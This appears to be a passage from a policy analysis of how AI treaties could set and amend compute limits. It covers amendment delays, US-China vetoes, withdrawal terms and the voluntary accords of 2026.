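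This trend loosens a strict limit even if no one amends it, so keeping the text fixed does not preserve what the parties agreed to. In the running example, the limit is 1 unit, and experts think it should be 10. If the danger depends only on how capable a model is, the right limit falls by a factor of three each year. After about two years it reaches 1, so the old limit is briefly correct. After four years it is about 0.12, so the old limit is about eight times too high.

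Now suppose that governments agree at the start to raise the limit to 10, but the amendment takes four years to enter into force. By then, 10 is 81 times too high. The amendment would have corrected the limit if it had taken effect in the first year, but after four years it would make a new error worse. Parties that foresaw this could refuse to ratify, but those that had already ratified would have to negotiate again.

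The right limit might fall more slowly than this, or even rise. If hospitals, banks and software companies learned to defend themselves against misuse, people could live safely with more capable models. But developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and training compute does not measure this. Slow procedures are a problem in either case, because nobody can know when drafting a limit whether it will turn out to be too high or too low.

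A judgement about AI can become outdated within months. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, leading models scored under 1% in March 2026. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The rise took about eight months, as long as the EU took to amend its AI Act. Test scores don't measure danger, but a treaty that defined dangerous AI by such a test would have been out of date before most amendments could take effect.

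Drafters could write the expected change into the treaty, for instance by making the compute limit fall by a fixed share each year unless the parties vote otherwise. The shipping climate plan and the Montreal Protocol both use schedules that tighten over time. Such a schedule would help with a steady trend, but the parties would have to correct it if they guessed the rate wrong. Meeting every year, as Miotti proposes, would help governments notice the error. The three-year interval in the other two drafts allows a 27-fold change between reviews, and Scher and colleagues accept that their interval may need to be shorter.

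### Few indispensable governments

An AI treaty could have fewer important parties than most environmental treaties, because only a few countries train the most capable models. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China could draw in nearly all other states. Two governments can meet quickly and do not have to wait for dozens of parliaments that are busy with other matters.

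But the United States and China would both have to accept an amendment. An amendment that needs 40 of 60 parties can pass despite 20 refusals, while one that needs both of two parties fails if either refuses. If an amendment needs all 60 parties and each has a 2% chance of refusing, it has a 30% chance of passing. With two parties, the chance falls to 30% only if each is about 45% likely to refuse. Whether two vetoes are better than sixty therefore depends on how badly the two parties disagree. The United States and China are rivals in the technology that the treaty would limit, and earlier evidence from disarmament treaties suggests that rivals ratify slowly.

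Each country is also likely to insist on a veto, since treaties that include powerful states often have strict amendment clauses. Scher and colleagues include the veto in their design, arguing that no AI agreement would work without both countries. A treaty that let a majority outvote either of them might be easier to correct in principle, but it might never be adopted.

The balance between the two countries could also change before they corrected an error. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If an amendment takes two years to take effect, the country that expected to gain from it may have lost its lead by then. This uncertainty might make governments more willing to accept an even-handed limit, or it might equally make the leading country reluctant to accept any limit while it is ahead.

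The right to leave gives the United States and China another way to press for a correction. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly an outside country could build a large data centre and catch up. Miotti would require six months. Scher and colleagues would require twelve, and a departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and the equipment for making such chips. These conditions would make a threat to leave over a faulty limit less believable, and so less likely to force a correction. They would also be hard to enforce against the United States or China.

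### The voluntary accords of 2026

Most of the international and industry-wide promises that governments and AI companies made in 2026 are voluntary, so their signers can revise them without ratification. On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

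The Accord therefore went from signature to specific deadlines in just over two months. If the first auditing standards turn out badly, the companies and the White House could replace them just as quickly, because they would not need approval from a parliament or a foreign government. However, a company could refuse to follow a stricter standard without breaking a treaty, and a later president could lose interest in the Accord.

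The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is similarly easy to change. The Next Web reported that its signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. They could add a compute limit at their next meeting and correct it at the one after. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so neither version of the limit would apply to them.
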